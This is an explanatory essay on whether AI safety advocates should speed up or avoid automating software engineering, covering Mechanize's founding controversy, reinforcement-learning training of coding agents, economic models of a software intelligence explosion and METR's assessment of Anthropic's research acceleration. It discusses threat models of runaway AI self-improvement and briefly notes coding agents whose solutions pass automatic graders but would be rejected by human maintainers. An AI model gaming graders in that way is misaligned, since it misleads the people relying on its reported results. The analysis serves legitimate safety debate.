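# Should the automation of software engineering be accelerated or avoided? The AI safety arguments

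## What is being automated and what the dispute is about

Software engineering automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of software engineers, from writing code to planning, testing and maintaining whole systems. The tools are coding agents, which are language models that can read a codebase, edit its files, run programs and try again when something breaks. They now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Some of that code goes into the next generation of AI systems, which is why the automation is disputed in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI from causing serious harm.

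Some people in that field want to slow the automation down, or at least take no part in it. They expect better coding agents to speed up AI development before anyone knows how to make very capable systems safe. Others answer that the automation will happen regardless, that one contributor makes little difference, that safety research benefits from the same tools, or that faster progress is good. The phrase "automating software engineering" covers several achievements of very different difficulty, though both sides often use it as if it meant only one.

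### Writing code, doing the job, doing AI research

Writing code means turning a description of wanted behaviour into a program that produces it. Software engineers also find out what customers need but cannot describe precisely, choose designs that will still be workable in three years, agree on changes with other teams, and take responsibility when the software fails. AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, only partly overlaps with this job. A developer of payroll software does no AI R&D, while a researcher at an AI company may both write code and decide which experiments should get scarce computing time.

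AI can write nearly all code without doing the rest of a software engineer's job. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) compare this to compilers, the programs that translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor. (The three founded Mechanize, a San Francisco company that builds training environments for coding agents.) Compilers produce nearly all machine code, and programmers still have jobs. Similarly, an endlessly scrolling web page required a lot of custom code in 2000 and takes a few lines in 2025, yet employment of software engineers grew over those 25 years. When one step takes less work, engineers spend their time on the steps that are still laborious.

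Mechanize still wanted to hire engineers, but its job description told applicants that they would write little code directly, since humans are now too slow at it, and would spend most of their time directing coding agents and judging the output. Simon Willison (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, summarises an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who use engineers' own accounts of their work to identify three bottlenecks to replacing them: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the product and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding of code, business and context that both of these require. They also note that in March 2025 New York began asking employers who file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause, and that none of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first full year said it was. This is weak evidence on its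 own, since employers may have reasons to keep quiet about AI, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

Erdil and his co-founders conclude that software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs that AI automates and also among the last, because parts of it are easy to automate but the whole job is not. They define full automation as the point at which technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. That would take a system able to handle nearly every responsibility a person can carry out at a computer. Such a system could also do most other office jobs, so they expect the profession to disappear only after AI has taken over a large share of white-collar work. But this conclusion depends on their strict definition, since the profession could shrink much earlier without disappearing if AI let one engineer do the work of twenty. For AI safety,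 too, how fast a partly automated laboratory can work matters more than when the last human engineer is replaced.

AI companies want to automate AI research as well as coding. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies racing to automate the research. People in AI safety distinguish work on capabilities (what an AI system can do) from alignment research (technical work meant to make AI systems reliably act as intended). Both consist largely of writing and running code, so a better coding agent helps both. Part of the dispute is over how much it helps each.

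### How developers train coding agents

A language model first learns to predict text, including a great deal of code. To turn it into an agent, developers train it on records of people doing the work, then use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Erdil and colleagues expect training on human examples, followed by RL, to automate software engineering. They argue that without the human examples, a model would fail every task and learn nothing from the scores.

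The arithmetic of a common RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the point exact. The model produces a group of attempts at the same task, and attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm gives each attempt an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then shifts the model towards attempts with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn 1, while six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and a failing one about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight pass, no attempt differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Improving models pass all their attempts on more tasks, so developers keep needing harder ones.

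Mechanize makes such tasks and sells them to AI laboratories, which use them to train models. Its description for applicants compares a task to a take-home exam. The model gets a prompt, a working environment and enough time to build something complex, and an automated grader then gives it a numerical score. One engineer is responsible for each task and spends about a week on it, mostly on the grader, because a carelessly written grader can give good work a low score. In one failure the company describes, the model was told to push its finished work to the main branch. It pushed the work to the main branch of its own copy of the project, but the grader checked only the original and gave it a score of zero.

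Code suits this method unusually well. A computer can check in seconds or minutes, without human help, whether a program passes a test. Failed attempts do no damage inside a sealed environment, and a laboratory can run thousands of attempts at once. Public repositories also hold an enormous amount of working software that can be turned into new exercises. By contrast, the verdict on a legal brief or a business plan comes late, takes an expert's time and may be disputed.

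*CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) turned that stock of software into training material almost automatically. AI agents explored existing open-source programs, wrote specifications of what the programs do, and built tests by running the original code and recording its behaviour. They then filtered the tasks by checking that they ran and by having models attempt them repeatedly. This produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. Training the language model MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks with GRPO raised its scores on all five benchmarks tried, including gains of 11.7% on one for fixing reported bugs and 17% on one for writing whole programs. At Mechanize's pace of a week per task, one engineer would need more than a century to make as many, though Mechanize aims at harder tasks with more careful grading. *CodeMidas* is also a small example of the feedback that worries critics, since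 AI agents did much of the work of making a better AI agent.

The method is limited because it needs a right answer to test against. Luo's agents could write reliable tests because the original program already supplied one. Erdil and colleagues list work for which no such answer exists: following the open-ended wishes of a customer who has no full specification in mind, keeping code maintainable, and avoiding early decisions that cannot be undone. Mechanize handles some of this work by giving a second language model a written list of things to check, which is more flexible than a test but less consistent.

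Size alone doesn't prevent a software project from being graded automatically. According to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese report on Mechanize, the company released a test in May 2026 that gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch. The project is big, but there is a clear standard for grading it because a correct emulator behaves the way the console does.

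### Mechanize and the controversy of 2025

Mechanize intensified the dispute because its founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Many people in AI safety relied on Epoch AI's data, and it had received millions from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had been researchers there. In April 2025 the three announced Mechanize, which would make environments, benchmarks and training data for "the full automation of the economy". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the company estimated its market at roughly $60 trillion, the amount the world's workers earn in a year. Besiroglu said at an event that the founders wanted full automation "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which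 cited the New York Times.

The reaction was harsh. Holly Elmore, director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has supported much AI safety work. On its forum, in *Jeroen W's Shortform*, Jeroen W feared a repeat of Anthropic. In Jeroen W's view, Anthropic's founders had ties to the movement, and the company ended up advancing AI capabilities.

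Chris Leong, another writer on the forum, objected on grounds of trust. Leong argued that forecasting groups need staff with varied views and outsiders who share information with them freely, and that both are harder to get if staff who worry less about AI risk use what they learn to start a company that speeds up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that a group that hires only people who expect advanced AI soon will produce forecasts that reflect its hiring criteria. David Mathers took a middle position, arguing that some people who expect advanced AI late, or are unsure when it will come, still do not want to hurry it.

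At that stage the founders could describe their project as separate from the race to build superhuman researchers. In their launch announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*, they bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary labour, not from "geniuses in a data center". On 30 May 2025, they published their plan for software engineering, the one ordinary occupation whose automation also feeds directly into AI R&D. The next day, in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a running thread begun in 2019, Leong called the choice even more irresponsible than the original plan and asked for an explanation.

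Barnett answered within hours and gave two independent reasons. First, he thought a "software singularity", a runaway process in which AI improves its own software faster and faster, was unlikely. Without one, he argued, automating software engineering brings no extraordinary gain beyond the share of white-collar wages that the work represents. Second, he wrote that even if he expected a software singularity, he would still favour speed, because people alive today would get large medical and economic benefits sooner and he saw no predictable long-term harm big enough to outweigh them.

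One reply in the thread asked whether he was sure enough that a singularity was unlikely to risk everything on that belief, and why, if he feared that progress might stall, he did not wait until it had. Another comment attributed the timing to a wish to cash in on the AI boom. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, treated that charge as a strawman but found it implausible that Mechanize was the best thing to do on altruistic grounds, even for someone who shared its founders' views. He thought that something else probably had more leverage and that cooperation with others deserved some weight.

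Some of this disagreement comes from different expectations about timing. In 2025 Barnett put the automation of all computer work 10 to 20 years away, and Besiroglu and Erdil said 20 to 30, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. The founders thought they were speeding up a slow process that their critics thought was already moving too fast.

According to Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, Google was in talks with Mechanize in August 2026 over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize then had about 35 people. By 12 September Google had completed the hiring deal and Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The reported price suggests that a leading developer thought the work would improve its models. It does not show how much sooner the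 whole field will reach a given level of capability, because Google was partly trying to catch up with competitors.

### Whose decision is at issue

Leong and Barnett were partly answering different questions. One is what an individual engineer should work on, such as whether Besiroglu should have stayed at Epoch AI or whether a programmer who worries about AI should take a job on a coding agent. Another is what a company should build, given its staff, customers and rivals. A third is what all developers should agree to, or what governments should require of them. Leong was asking about the founders and their company. Barnett's answer, that faster AI is good for the world, would apply as much to a government's decision as to his own.

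An argument can settle one of these decisions and leave the others open. Suppose a hundred companies are building coding agents, and any one of them could close without delaying the field by a week. An engineer at one of them then has little reason to think that resigning will reduce the danger. But a rule that bound all hundred might delay the field by years, so the engineer could consistently keep the job and vote for the rule. Conversely, someone who thinks a general slowdown is desirable but unenforceable may still refuse to build coding agents, either because they think their skills would do more good in alignment research or because taking part seems wrong to them regardless of the effect.

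### The chain of claims behind "avoid"

The case for avoiding this work rests on four claims, and each of the usual counterarguments attacks a particular one.

1. Better coding agents speed up AI R&D considerably. Barnett's doubt about a software singularity belongs here. If progress depends mainly on computing power, experiments and data, then cheap code removes only one constraint among several.

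2. Faster AI R&D brings dangerous capabilities before alignment research is ready for them. The reply is that alignment researchers use coding agents too. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relays a remark by the researcher Neel Nanda that the junior researchers he supervises already work much faster with AI help. That is second-hand and says nothing about whether capabilities researchers gain more. Another reply is that delay can build up an overhang, unused potential such as spare computing power, which later allows a sudden jump.

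3. The added danger outweighs what people gain by having advanced AI sooner. Barnett denies this when he points to the medical and economic benefits for people now alive.

4. Holding back would slow the automation down. Those who think it inevitable deny this for everyone. Those who say that one contributor changes little deny it only for the engineer or the company.

These are all matters of degree, and for a single contribution they multiply. Let *c* be how many months sooner better coding agents arrive because of the contribution, after allowing for what others would have done anyway. Let *s* be the months of overall AI progress gained for each of those months, and *r* the rise in the probability of catastrophe for each month of overall progress gained. The added risk is then roughly *c* × *s* × *r*. With invented figures of one month, one third and 0.1 percentage points, it is about 0.03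 percentage points, to be weighed against the benefits of the same speed-up. The added risk is small if any of the three is small enough. The formula assumes that *s* stays constant. A software singularity would break that assumption, which is why much of the argument between Barnett and his critics was about whether one is likely.

Some of the counterarguments also contradict each other. A defender of Mechanize cannot consistently claim that its work is too small a part of the field to bring danger closer but will still bring the medical benefits closer.

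## How automated coding could speed up AI development

Better coding agents can speed up AI development because AI systems are software and, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026), "software is made out of code". The size of this speedup determines the factor *s* in the formula for added risk. Several steps lie between faster coding and a better AI system, and some of the gain can be lost at each.

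### From faster coding to better coding agents

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a change to the training method would save computing power. To test this, the researcher writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. A coding agent cuts the writing and debugging from days to hours. The company gains research labour without hiring anyone, and the researcher can test more ideas each month, as long as there are chips to run the experiments on.

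Successful experiments produce algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same performance from less computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that doubles its efficiency can use its existing chips to train a model that would otherwise have needed twice as many. More effective compute produces a more capable model, which is usually also a better coding agent for the next round of research.

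The last step of the argument is the oldest, dating from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The present argument starts with much less capable systems, agents that do only part of a research team's work, so its proponents have to show that partial help is enough to matter. They also have to address a possibility that Good passed over, that each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

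AI progress also depends on chips, which AI helps to design. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because improvements there feed back into research much faster. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better hardware requires factories and data centres that take years to build.

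### What a tenfold speed-up in coding would do

An example with invented figures shows how the gain shrinks on the way. Coding makes up 40% of research work, and agents make it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 hours of other work and 4 hours of coding. The labour uplift, which is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to achieve the same, is:

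1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which the agents do not increase. Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute count equally, each is raised to the power ½. Multiplying labour by 1.56 while compute stays the same then makes algorithmic progress √1.56 ≈ 1.25 times as fast. Progress also comes from companies training on more chips each year. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress is 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 ≈ 1.13 times as fast.

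With these figures, having the better agents one month sooner gains about four days of progress, so *s* is about 0.13. Making coding instantaneous would add little, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. The labour uplift would stop at 1.67, and overall progress would stop at 1.15 times its old pace.

The example keeps the mix of work fixed, which makes its estimate pessimistic, because researchers will choose projects that use more code once it takes very little effort to produce. If different kinds of work can replace each other as easily as in a Cobb–Douglas function, the labour uplift is 10 to the power 0.4, or about 2.5, and overall progress runs 1.29 times as fast.

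### What it would take to double the pace

METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where Ajeya Cotra works, had just reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in the year before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from this doubling in pace to calculate how large the labour uplift must be if AI caused it.

For overall AI progress to double in speed, algorithmic progress has to more than double, because AI has not sped up the growth of training compute. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has to be 2 to 3 times as fast. (The figure is exactly 3 in the example above, where algorithms account for half of progress.) If labour and experiment compute contribute equally to algorithmic progress, the labour uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries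 sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

A tenfold uplift would achieve more than a tenfold larger staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure, but this is only weak support because people judge their own productivity badly. Cunningham and colleagues think that an earlier report of a fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff was very likely too high. The squaring also depends on the equal weights. If labour counted for one third instead of half, the uplift would have to be the cube, or 8 to 27 times.

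Cotra's figures also imply that automation has to extend far beyond coding. If the mix of work stays fixed, even infinitely fast agents produce a fourfold uplift only if they do 75% of the research work, and a ninefold uplift only if they do 89%. They would also have to plan experiments, work out why training runs fail and interpret the results. If coding is 40% of the work, an agent that only codes cannot double the pace of progress, however fast it is.

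### When the loop accelerates

Both calculations treat the agents' abilities as given. A runaway process would need more than that: each improvement in software would have to add enough research labour to bring the next improvement sooner. Most models of this start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

*g* = *c* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

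Here *A* is the level of the software, for instance how efficiently it uses computing power, and *g* is the growth rate of *A*. *L* is research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves.

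As long as people do the research, steady progress requires a growing number of researchers. The growth rate *g* stays constant only if *λ* times the growth rate of labour equals *β* times the growth rate of software. Economists can therefore estimate *λ*/*β* from a period of steady progress by dividing the growth rate of software by that of research labour.

Once AI does all the research, labour no longer depends on hiring. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes:

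*g* = *c*′ · *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ*/*β* exceeds 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates without new chips or people. If it equals 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If it is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

That workforce could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower.

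To work out how fast the loop might run, Chan and colleagues use estimates for three areas of AI research from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which average *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

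This calculation uses an unusually high *λ*. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of discovery, whereas economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1. Setting *λ* to 1 and keeping the ratio the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*.

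These papers define *r* differently, which can confuse readers comparing them. Chan and colleagues use it for *λ*/*β*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the same equation but uses *r* for 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point but generally differ elsewhere.

### Current estimates

Published estimates of *λ*/*β* lie on both sides of 1. The lowest in the table below comes from a 2024 study of chess programs by Anson Ho and two later founders of Mechanize, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision to produce an estimate for the research group Forethought. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects these figures and adds a new one, based mainly on the fall in the computing power a model needs to reach a given score on hard science questions.

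| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

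Only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. The estimates also measure somewhat different things, and most rely on training efficiency. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs, and nobody knows whether research improves both kinds of efficiency equally.

All this assumes that AI already does the whole of the research. For a period when people and AI share the work, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition with three factors, whose product must exceed 1:

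(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of capabilities to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research corresponds to *λ*/*β*. They set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third factor from how training compute has related to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point separates Claude Opus 4.7 from Claude Opus 4.8.

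Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineers' productivity. If the uplift has since risen to the fourfold level that Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9% to productivity. This estimate is generous, because research effort depends on experiment compute as well as labour. If the two count equally, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, and the figure falls to about 4.4% per point.

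But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend, and whether the condition is met depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Cotra, writing seven weeks later with METR's newer evidence from Anthropic, is more alarmed. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

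### Scarce chips

Computing power limits how many ideas a company can test, even if it adds more researchers, human or AI. Experiments already use most of the computing power that companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's models used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024.

Jones's equation has no term for compute, and the estimates of *λ*/*β* come from years when AI companies were buying chips very quickly. The estimates may therefore overstate what researchers can achieve without more chips. If they measure what labour and compute achieve when they grow together, and the two contribute equally, then holding compute fixed halves *λ*. The ratio behind the 17-month calculation would then fall from about 1.39 to about 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

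If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, since they make compute go further by the same proportion in experiments and in full-scale training. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a big AI workforce might get much better at this. It could also look for improvements that need few or no experiments.

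Some algorithms also help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when training compute is plentiful than when it is scarce. If the stock of chips were fixed, such improvements would eventually stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the boom in chips may explain the pattern, since companies that expect to have more compute next year look for methods that exploit it. Companies stuck with the same chips might look for other kinds of improvements and find more than the historical record suggests.

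Attempts to measure how well labour can substitute for experiment compute have been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Retraining time

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, however fast the AI researchers work. In the 17-month schedule, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, so several doublings would have to happen during one run. Companies can avoid part of the delay by improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods shorten the run, but it is unknown how much time either can save.

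In Jones's equation, improvements compound continuously, without delay, so if *λ* exceeds *β* once AI does the research, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. Real improvements come in steps, and Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Ord shows that if this time never falls below some minimum, *A* stays finite, because only a limited number of steps can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

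Growth can still be extremely fast under these conditions. A capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is growing faster than exponentially, although it never becomes infinite. Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would start with exponential growth at the speed of human research, accelerate as automation shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential at the speed of machines, and finally level off. Retraining time limits that faster pace, so it is a good argument against a literal singularity but a weaker one against a severalfold acceleration.

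### Tasks that resist automation

If agents speed up only some of the work, the remaining work limits the overall pace, as in the example where instantaneous coding raised it by only 15%. The standard feedback model leaves out this problem because it counts research labour as a single number, which means that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

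Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, a company has a vast AI workforce waiting for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Acceleration sustains itself only if the return on research is above 1 for both efficiency and capability. AI never has to automate everything for this to happen, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough.

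The estimated return on capability is 3.45. It is based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Given the range of task lengths in METR's data, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still had to do. The return on efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed to keep the loop going.

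Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of input values from their plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli points out that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. On these figures, tasks that resist automation are a smaller obstacle than how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run.

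The high figure for capability is open to doubt. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's collection. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot be used to answer the objection about scarce chips.

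Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven automation could speed up AI development only briefly. Suppose training requires two processes that both use compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. The total compute needed falls quickly at first, but soon the other process accounts for nearly all of it, and further work on the first achieves almost nothing. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

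Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce systems that are superhuman at everything, because the systems would lack practice material. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) The internet contains a great deal of code, but for most other jobs it contains descriptions and advice rather than the work itself. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed also argues that simulated practice would not fill the gap, because researchers inside a data centre could not tell whether success in the simulation carried over to the world. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

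This objection casts more doubt on how broadly the loop would improve AI than on whether the loop would occur. AI research happens on computers, and an agent can often find out quickly whether a change to an algorithm helps. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with AI improving rapidly at designing algorithms, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and more slowly at everything else. A narrow system might also discover a much better way of learning from little data, and the progress would then spread to other areas. Reed doubts this too, because researchers would need a varied set of real problems to test a new way of learning before they could recognise it as better.

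### Ideas that get harder to find

In the most ambitious version of the argument, self-improving AI keeps accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that this claim requires extraordinary evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest discoveries are made first, so later ones take more work. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Clever AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries would be harder for any researcher to make.

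The feedback models already include this effect as the exponent *β*, and they predict acceleration only if AI labour grows fast enough to outweigh it. Thorstad's example of computer chips can support either side. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because the industry kept adding labour and capital. An AI feedback loop would automatically add labour but not capital.

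Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. Computing power has grown exponentially, but the ratings of chess and Go programs have risen only linearly. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this point. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning, so a linear rise in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

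Thorstad's criticism of earlier philosophers has held up better. David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, shows nothing about a long series of improvements. The newer estimates of *λ*/*β* use much more data, but they have a similar weakness because they describe returns at past levels of software. The 17-month schedule assumes those returns will last while software becomes 512 times better. Chan and colleagues accept that the ratio must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but they do not claim to know when.

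Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a serious problem for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore weakest against predictions of a limited acceleration.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, thought a software singularity unlikely. His two co-founders and Ho estimated the ratio at 0.83 for chess, which fits that view. This is weak evidence, because the estimate's range extends to 1.12 and chess programs are a poor substitute for language models. Ho's later work with Whitfill put the ratio above 1.

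But suppose that 0.83 is right for AI research as a whole, and that agents give a one-time tenfold boost to research labour and never improve after that, while companies keep hiring as before. Progress jumps, then gradually slows to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. By then, software is 10 to the power 0.83, or about 6.8, times better than it would have been without the agents. If algorithmic efficiency otherwise triples every year, that puts algorithmic progress about 21 months ahead. If experiment compute matters as much as labour and the agents add none, the lead is about ten months.

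## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

Nobody can observe how fast AI development would have gone without AI, so every measurement of the speed-up is indirect. Researchers have compared the current pace with an earlier one, counted the code and experiments that companies produce, asked staff how much AI helps them, and timed programmers with and without it. The results range from a 20% slowdown to a 45-fold increase in output, largely because the methods measure different things.

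### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that until late 2026, most information about AI's role in building AI came from AI companies. METR then spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, where it interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

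The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models.

The confidence interval assumes one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

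METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change soon.

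Outsiders cannot check METR's 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra notes. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. Even the full evidence would not settle the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

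METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The team does not seem to have simply confirmed its own expectations. According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

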